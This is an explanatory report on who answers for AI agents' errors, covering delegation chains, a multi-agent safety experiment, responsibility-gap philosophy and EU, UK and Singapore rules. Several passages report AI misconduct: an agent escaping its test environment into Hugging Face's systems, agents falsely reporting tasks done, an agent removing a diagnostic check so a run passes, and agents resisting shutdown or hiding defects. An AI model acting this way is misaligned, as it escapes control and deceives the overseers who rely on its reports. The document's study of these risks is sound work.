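An authorised request can still be a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory. It refers to the range of instructions that a person who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking critically. An AI agent's safety training and system instructions determine its zone, and the agent complies with any request that breaks no firm rule.

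This becomes more dangerous as chains grow. Suppose the refund agent misreads a complaint and asks for €150 when the customer is owed €15. The payment agent passes the request on because it is valid and below €200, and the provider's agent accepts it as a valid transfer. Neither considers whether the amount is right. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge the sender or ask a person. They warn that asking too often would cause approval fatigue.

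Restricting an agent's access can also widen the zone. If the payment agent may not see the order, it cannot notice that the vase cost €15. The shop could send it the purchase price along with the card reference, which would reveal little about the customer and allow one useful check.

### Accountability along the chain

The shop cannot easily watch the provider's agent, which belongs to another company. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one it delegates to and send a signed report back up the chain. The shop would then check the payment agent's work and whether that agent had properly checked the work of the provider's agent. A signature proves who wrote a report, but not that the report is correct, so they suggest that a trusted third party certify how each agent monitors others.

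Liability would follow the contracts. If the provider's agent sends the money to the wrong person, the shop claims against whoever it has a contract with, and that party can't avoid the claim by blaming a subcontractor, but can claim against its own supplier. In practice, the liable parties have to be the companies that run the agents, although Tomašev and colleagues write as if agents themselves could be liable.

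In a long chain, these claims may never reach anyone who can pay. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points agreed in advance at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would support either choice. They also suggest signed spending mandates, which cap how much an agent can lose.

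A firebreak between the shop's own two agents would change little, because the shop bears the loss either way. A firebreak between the shop and the provider could settle who pays before anything goes wrong, if the provider accepts the liability and has the money.

Stopping an agent can also harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a personal agent is securing a rented flat when the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history. A security monitor ends the exchange, which protects her data but loses her the holding deposit, and she never gets to choose between them. Whoever sets up a firebreak should therefore also decide who deals with the unfinished work. If a refund is stopped, for example, the shop could tell the customer about the delay and put her case at the front of the manager's queue.

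### When no agent looks after the whole

Agents that share a task can fail even if every handover works. In social psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in AI agents. It compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran the same model. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

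One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The task therefore showed which goal the agents would sacrifice.

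Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore did not predict how its teams would behave on the other.

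Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer it was responsible for the whole system's safety did not help, and neither did making programmers report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models.

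Two other measures did better. In one, the project manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and able to change any file. In the other, it wrote a safety specification and shared it with everyone before dividing the work. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and, in the other, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

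| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Only combining the two measures worked fairly consistently. The lead alone barely improved scores on the news task, and even with both measures, teams still scored below single agents on that task.

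To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours were less common in ordinary teams, because agents kept to their own parts and sometimes ignored the harm or left it to others. On the sepsis task, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents and 76% of the safety lead's benefit, but only 6% of the specification's. The specification seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious. These shares are correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility is a much weaker explanation for the news task, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap and the result was not statistically significant.

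The experiment used only Claude models, and its teams built software instead of passing payments along a chain. Still, it points to a conflict with the rule that authority should narrow. The programmers acted as narrow authority would require, so often nobody checked the software as a whole, while the safety lead helped partly because it had access to everyone's work. The shop could resolve this conflict by letting one agent read the whole chain's logs and stop payments, but not make them.

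## Who can fairly be held responsible for what an agent did?

It usually seems fair to blame someone for a harm only if she knew what she was doing and could have acted differently. When an AI agent causes the harm, perhaps nobody meets both conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a gap in responsibility and how much such a gap would matter.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not behave as specified. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

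Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to passenger traffic and leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. They may not even be defective, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

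The refund agent raises the same problem even if its model never changes after installation. The model is a neural network, so nobody can read its rules and work out how it will treat a particular complaint. But the shop can still foresee the kind of error the agent will make, and at an error rate of 2% it should expect about 12 wrong decisions a day.

The agent's error rate matters to whether the shop should have used it, and to what the shop should have done about the mistakes it expected. Matthias thinks such figures do not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that any one lift will. He is right that the rate cannot rule out a single failure, but he grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

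### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias's problem the culpability gap and distinguish it from three others. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why software made a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. In an active responsibility gap, which exists before anything goes wrong, the people who design or use a system do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

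These gaps need different remedies. After its agent refunded €90 too little for the coffee machine, the shop needed someone who knew that keeping the instructions current was part of her job, because finding the person at fault would not by itself have helped the next customer.

A responsibility gap can also arise without any learning machine, through the problem of many hands, in which each contributor can truthfully say that she neither intended nor controlled the outcome. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may combine instructions from its system prompt and its user with its own generated text and results from tools, sensors and other agents. If the combination causes harm, it may be impossible to trace that harm to one instruction.

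### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible, people sometimes blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

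During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. A valve stuck open was draining the cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank. Newspapers reported human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew in control. They failed to recover from a stall. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Two of the pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus had already begun to replace the sensors on that model.

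Elish argues that the public concentrated on these operators' mistakes and overlooked those of designers, managers and regulators. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

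The operator is not always blamed for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already spent months finding evidence against the manufacturer. This suggests that an operator is most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and she appears to have had a chance to stop it.

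The shop's manager is in that position whenever he approves a large refund. If he accepts the agent's recommendation to refund €300 for an undamaged table, his click may be the only human decision on record. It would be fair to blame him if he had the time and information to investigate but didn't. If the shop expected him to approve dozens of cases an hour, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed his job.

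### Replies to the gap

One reply is that someone chose to use the agent. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks escaped from its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took over several days. No person had directed each one, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that describing this as a model that "went rogue" misplaces accountability. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly object that the word "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who trained a system, set its permissions and put it to use.

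This reply identifies people who made choices, but does not show that they chose badly. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, legal responsibility for agents and machines depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible.

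Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, that AI has standards of reasonable care comparable to those for bridges. The objection is sound, but it makes the gap look less permanent than Matthias supposed, because regulators and professions can write such standards, although they have not finished doing so for agents.

Another answer is that whoever benefits from an agent should answer for it, regardless of fault. The refund agent saves the shop about 20 hours of work a day, so it seems fair for the shop, rather than the customer, to pay for the agent's errors. This is a good argument about who should pay, but it is less helpful for deciding who should explain, because the shop's investors also benefit and cannot tell the customer why she received €90. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists a related proposal by Goetze, in which people bear vicarious responsibility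 for a system because they are morally entangled with it.

The shop can avoid that difficulty if it assigns responsibility by role beforehand, because it can then choose someone who is able to explain. But it must still justify asking her about an error she could not have foreseen.

### Strict moral answerability

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the driver is morally answerable because he caused the harm and because driving obliged him to guard against such harm. The child's parents may demand that he explain what happened and what care he took. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not depend on fault.

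Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who could not take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver's reasons for protecting pedestrians still apply after the accident, and giving the parents an answer is part of the best he can now do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, not as conclusive proof.

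Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, extend the idea to AI agents, starting from the duties of a role. Someone who supervises students must guard against neglecting them, whether she answers her own mail or has a secretary agent do it. If she uses an agent, she fulfils this duty by writing its instructions, inspecting what it does and revising the instructions. If a student loses supervision because the agent declined a meeting, she should therefore be judged mainly on whether her instructions and inspections were adequate to her role. Whether she could have foreseen that refusal matters much less, because she delegated the work so that she would not have to control each message.

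The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for harm that reflects their judgement, and that harm reflects their judgement only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it in the situation at hand. The supervisor had no such chance if she never saw the request. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance whenever she wrote or revised the agent's instructions. She could have taken precautions then against that type of harm, which they count as a way of responding to the reasons against it.

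She therefore owes the student an answer even if her precautions were faultless, and the student can ask for one without first proving that they weren't. She might justify or excuse what happened, or show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these answers is true, she should acknowledge the harm or apologise. A person who is strictly answerable can still avoid blame by showing that she took proper care. Strict liability is harsher, because she may be punished or have to pay compensation however careful she was.

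Critics could accept all this and still say that there is a culpability gap, because there may be nobody to blame. Kiener responds that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a gap. He asks why people who have a fair and workable practice of demanding answers would also need blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest some reasons: blame gives people an incentive to take care, and without it victims may be less likely to receive compensation.

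Those reasons are strong when someone was careless, and demanding an answer is a good way to find out whether anyone was. When everyone took proper care, insisting on blaming someone would only create another moral crumple zone. Strict answerability leaves the culpability gap open in those cases, which seems right.

### Four failures behind one wrong refund

Baum and colleagues describe four ways an agent's instructions can fail to govern what it does. In a specification failure, the instructions are incomplete or unsuitable. In a translation failure, the software does not put them into a form the agent can use. In a compliance failure, the agent does not follow them. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares what the agent did with what it should have done.

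The principal is normally responsible for specification and inspection, and the software provider for translation and compliance. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal, so it does not directly cover a business such as the shop, where several employees share the principal's duties. It can still serve as a starting point for working out who is responsible for the €90 refund.

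| Failure | How it could produce the €90 refund | What the record would show | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody told the agent about the 60-day returns period | The shop's instructions say 30 days | The head of customer service |
| Translation | The shop entered 60 days, but the software kept using an old copy | The saved instructions say 60 days and the text sent to the model says 30 | The software supplier |
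| Compliance | The agent received the new rule and ignored it | The text sent to the model says 60 days, but the agent paid half | The software supplier |
| Inspection | Earlier late returns had the same error, and nobody looked | A series of half refunds that no reviewer opened | Whoever reviews the agent's work |

In the shop's case, the record shows a specification failure. If the agent had been making the same mistake for weeks, there was also an inspection failure, which explains why the error continued but not how it began. The customer receives the same €90 in every row of the table, so only the record can show which of the four explanations is right. The shop needs a copy of the text the model received, because the shop's saved instructions would not reveal a translation failure.

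The table is only a starting point. An apparent inspection failure may be the supplier's responsibility if the software gives reviewers no practical way to compare late returns. A compliance failure may be the shop's responsibility if the supplier had warned that the model sometimes ignores instructions and the shop still relied on a prompt when it could have used a fixed check. If nothing failed, the head of customer service still has to answer the customer but doesn't have to admit fault.

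### When too many people are answerable

Kiener argues that AI agents create an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He imagines a self-driving car whose software sometimes mistakes a brief clearing in fog for safe conditions and speeds up. Its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. In Kiener's view, the software's engineer and the car's owner are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. Contributing more may strengthen a person's duty to answer and be a reason to ask them first.

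Holding everyone answerable for every error an agent makes would be unworkable, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that someone can resolve this dilemma by volunteering to answer for the error. Critics object that a person cannot create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and that by stepping forward she permits people to single her out without treating her unfairly.

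A shop can arrange this in advance by asking its head of customer service to agree to answer for the agent. Her agreement makes it fair to approach her first, but it does not make her the cause of every error or release the supplier from responsibility. It also means little if she cannot refuse the role, change the agent's instructions or obtain the supplier's records. Without those powers, she would be a moral crumple zone, chosen in advance to take the blame for failures she had little control over.

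### Moral luck

Suppose two shops extend their returns periods and both forget to tell their agents. In one shop, an employee notices the mistake before any customer tries to return something after the old deadline. In the other, the agent refuses such a return and the customer loses €90. The shops were equally careless, but only the second has to answer to a customer. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge others partly by things outside their control.

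Baum and colleagues accept that their account changes this luck without removing it. A principal depends less on whether the agent happens to act well in one case, and more on whether the instructions she wrote under uncertainty happen to cover the cases that arise. The danger is that people will treat any omission as negligence once it has caused harm. Baum and colleagues answer that she must explain herself whether she was lucky or not, and that blame depends on what she could reasonably have anticipated.

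In theory this protects an unlucky principal, but it is hard for the people who judge her to apply, since an omission looks more obvious after the damage. The shop can help them by noting the risks it considered in its record of the instructions when it writes them. It can also review the instructions regularly, even when no one has complained, which would expose the lucky shop's omission too.

### Does an agent need something to lose?

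The prospect of sanctions can restrain a human scientist but not an AI agent. *Accountability Asymmetry* illustrates this with an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, but this would hide evidence that the scientists need. The agent might predict exactly what the shortcut would hide and take it anyway, because it has no career or reputation to protect.

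Trying to make agents punishable could make them harder to control. Designers might one day build agents that care about their reputation or continued operation, but *Accountability Asymmetry* warns that such an agent could resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

When an autopilot or a medical device causes harm, people hold its makers and users responsible rather than punishing the device. *Accountability Asymmetry* says this reasoning is partly right for AI agents too. Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm, but unless the firm puts controls in place before the agent acts, liability only determines who pays afterwards.

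This suggests that accountability requires that the principal, but not necessarily the delegate, can face sanctions. The shop can be the actor in Bovens's sense even though the agent cannot. The shop can also decide how much authority to give the agent, a decision it would still have to make if the agent feared punishment.

Sanctions on the principal are an imperfect substitute, however, because they work only if someone discovers the errors. Suppose the agent's 12 daily errors each underpay a customer by €20, and only one customer in ten complains. The shop withholds €240 a day that it owes and on average pays back €24. Each complaint would have to cost the shop €200 before the errors stopped being profitable, and more than that before the shop gained by paying for better checks.

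The threat of punishment can also deter an employee from a shortcut her employer never imagined, because she knows when she is doing something she would have to hide. A principal can't write a specific rule to stop an agent from taking an unforeseen shortcut, and so has to rely on general limits, such as the daily cap, and on reviewers who are independent of the agent.

Those reviewers cannot simply trust what the agent tells them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents often treat their owner as the responsible party but do not reliably act as if they were accountable to that owner. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed that they had not. A principal who repeated such a report would unknowingly give a false account, so she needs records the agent did not write.

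The substitute fails completely if nobody can find the principal, as with the agent that attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, or if the principal has no money and no reputation to lose. An employee of a company with nothing to lose could still be dismissed or prosecuted, but if the company used an AI agent instead, there would be no one left to sanction.

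## What do law and regulators require?

Courts and regulators mostly hold the organisations that supply or use an AI agent responsible for it, which avoids the philosophical dispute about blame. No major legal system lets a customer sue the agent itself. Legal systems differ more in what organisations must do before anything goes wrong, and they seldom specify how much human oversight is enough.

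### When an agent is high-risk under EU law

The EU's AI Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, and that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. An agent's obligations therefore depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes in other systems and whose rights those actions affect.

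The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if an annex to the Act lists its intended use. The listed uses include hiring, judging creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task for one of these uses are exempt, unless they profile people.

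An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer service agent that pays refunds is high-risk only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. The shop must still tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must follow data protection law. If the shop let the refund agent offer a replacement table in monthly instalments and decide who could afford them, the agent would be judging creditworthiness. It would then probably be high-risk even if no plan exceeded €200, because neither a spending limit nor a level of autonomy determines the category.

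The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly, but separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

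### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A shop that builds its own agent is both. A shop that buys an ordinary refund agent and starts using it to decide on credit also takes on the provider's duties, because it has changed the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one.

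Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to adopt. The measures must enable the overseer, as far as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

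Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the professional testers in Anthropic's study refused few dangerous commands.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. If they use the system for a purpose listed in the annex and it makes or helps make decisions about people, they must tell those people. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A customer who asks after eight months why the agent refused her instalments may find that the shop has deleted the log, unless the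 system's purpose required keeping it longer.

Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither article sets how many errors an overseer must catch or how many cases she may handle in a day. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, where usually at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

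### Can an agent whose behaviour drifts comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, perhaps because it remembers earlier cases. It is legally difficult to distinguish adaptation that the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

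Other parts of the Act support their conclusion. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify possible substantial modifications. Article 43 exempts changes in a system that keeps learning from counting as substantial modifications, but only if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment. A provider that cannot tell what changed will have trouble showing that the exemption applies.

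Suppose the instalment agent writes notes after each application and reads them before the next. Over four months, its refusal rate rises from 20% to 30%. If the supplier kept dated copies of the notes, instructions, model version and tools, it could run old applications through each version and find out which change, if any, raised the rate. If the agent overwrote its notes, the supplier could not tell whether the agent had become stricter or the applicants had become poorer.

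However, this conclusion is limited because it depends heavily on what counts as "untraceable". A provider can prevent some drift by fixing the model version and clearing the agent's memory after every case, though this also discards what the agent has learned. The Act does not clearly require anyone to explain a change inside the neural network. Linking the change to a new tool, an update or a set of stored notes may be enough, although no court has decided this.

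A provider could detect most drift and still miss a change that harms a small group. If it reruns 200 randomly chosen old applications each week and the agent's treatment of 3% of all applications has changed, the sample has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰⁰) of containing at least one affected case. If the change affects only one applicant in 500, the chance falls to 33%.

The word "currently" also matters because providers now have until December 2027 to comply, and some may solve the problem by then. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents and that most of the technical standards were still working drafts. A provider that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply, though it may also show compliance in other ways.

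Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is useful even if their conclusion about drift proves too strong, because the shop's supplier could hardly notice that the agent had begun making credit decisions if nobody had listed what it did before.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

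Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence, although other laws still apply. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is addressed to organisations that build their own agents or buy them.

The framework has four parts. An organisation should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The technical part recommends testing whether the agent follows policy and uses its tools properly, then releasing it gradually. Users should learn what the agent can do, what data it can reach and which tasks remain theirs. Employees who work with agents also need to keep their basic skills, partly so the business can continue if the agent fails.

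IMDA warns that responsibility can become diffuse when several companies contribute to one agent. It asks organisations to define the duties of their own staff and of outside suppliers. Version 1.5 distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a system or application on it. At the shop, one company might supply the model, another the platform and a third the refund application. If the application keeps sending the model an old returns policy, the shop needs to know which supplier must correct it and which must provide the logs, and a contract can specify both in advance.

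Under IMDA's framework, checkpoints should come before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The shop's €200 rule is a checkpoint of the second kind. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent's work at scale. It advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly, and version 1.5 of the framework adds that they should monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

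The last recommendation goes further than the text of Article 14, because the audit checks whether oversight keeps working after the organisation has set it up. But no regulator will penalise a company under the framework for skipping the audit.

### Existing law in the UK

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act, so its regulators apply existing law to agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), about personal agents that act for consumers. Organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for their use and for complying with existing law, as Poultney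 (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*. The ICO has said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

*Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists practical questions that the joint statement raises for businesses: how a consumer gives an agent permission to act, who discloses the commercial interests that influence its recommendations, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how the consumer can put it right.

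On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers that set out what its members expect of companies launching personal agents. The regulators want companies to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against those requirements, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Meta, which was then launching a personal agent called Muse in the UK, changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the ICO.

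Adding a tool to an agent later can raise legal questions that the original product did not. In an example from Legal 500, a retailer may be happy to let an agent check an order's status but want a separate assessment before letting it request a refund. If the contract lets the supplier update the agent at will, the supplier may in effect decide how much authority the agent has.

The CMA's March guidance is more specific for businesses that use agents to serve customers. It advises testing the agent before deployment and correcting problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. It also recommends regular checks but doesn't specify their frequency or sample size.

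The FCA published its expectations for the financial sector on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built or bought the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must show that they understand how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates and which controls would manage them, including under stress.

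Whether a company needs the FCA's permission to offer an agent depends on what the agent does, not on whether the company calls itself a technology provider. A company whose agent explains a household's spending may not need authorisation, but one whose agent arranges a loan probably will.

In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which National Law Review summarises in *AI in UK Financial Services*, but it has not proposed new rules for AI. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who governed them, so when risks emerged they had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a formality.

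These expectations have hardly been tested on very autonomous agents. *AI In Financial Services* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledges that agents also raise new questions about how data protection law applies, for example when an agent's access to data keeps changing. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

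### Financial regulators and the limits of approval

Some financial officials doubt that human approval is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. A similar concern, about how much people can review at scale, shaped the advice on oversight in the FSB's June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

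The final version, published on 15 October, calls for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval (The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). This is compatible with the officials' doubts if the triggers require approval only in a few important cases. The shop's €200 limit is a trigger based only on the amount. The shop could add others, such as a change of bank details just before a refund, and let the agent settle more of the routine cases to free the manager's time.

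The FSB also withdrew a draft recommendation that financial institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), their actions and capabilities can also change when they receive new tools or prompts. The CMA does compare agents with employees, but to make a point about responsibility. A business may have to answer for an agent as it would for an employee and still need to manage the two very differently.

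The FSB's guidance does not bind anyone. National authorities can still draw on it when they supervise banks.

### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an "agent" has long meant a person who can act for someone else (the principal), for instance by making contracts. An agent has actual authority to do something when the principal's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe that the principal wants the agent to do it. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct give a third party reason to believe that the agent may do it, even if the principal has privately forbidden it. For example, a shop owner might tell the shop's buyer, who regularly orders furniture, to spend no more than €3,000. If the buyer then orders €5,000 worth from a regular supplier who does not know about the limit, the shop will probably have to pay.

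These rules fit AI agents awkwardly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is unclear what that means for software. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and can be liable for exceeding his authority, but software has no legal duties and no money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

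Suppose the refund agent emails a customer that she will get €350 for a damaged table, although it is authorised to settle only cases up to €200. The customer cannot know about the limit. If an employee had written the email, she could argue that he had apparent authority. If the software is only an instrument, she can argue more simply that the shop itself made the promise. She has a good case either way, but the shop's internal limit is even less relevant to the second argument.

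In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

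An obvious mistake may be different. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), automated trading software had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew that the other was mistaken, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. It could do this because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always responded to the same input in the same way. Nobody specifies in advance each answer that a language model agent will give, so it is less clear whose knowledge would count if the refund agent offered €35,000 for the table.

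Apparent authority is harder to establish when the agent acts for the customer. If a personal agent orders a €900 sofa, its own assurance that the customer agreed is not enough, because apparent authority must come from something the customer, as principal, said or did. Linking her payment account to the agent might count. According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what it may do and whether to accept payments it instructs.

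### New liability rules

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still establish liability under some other rule, and the defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was at fault.

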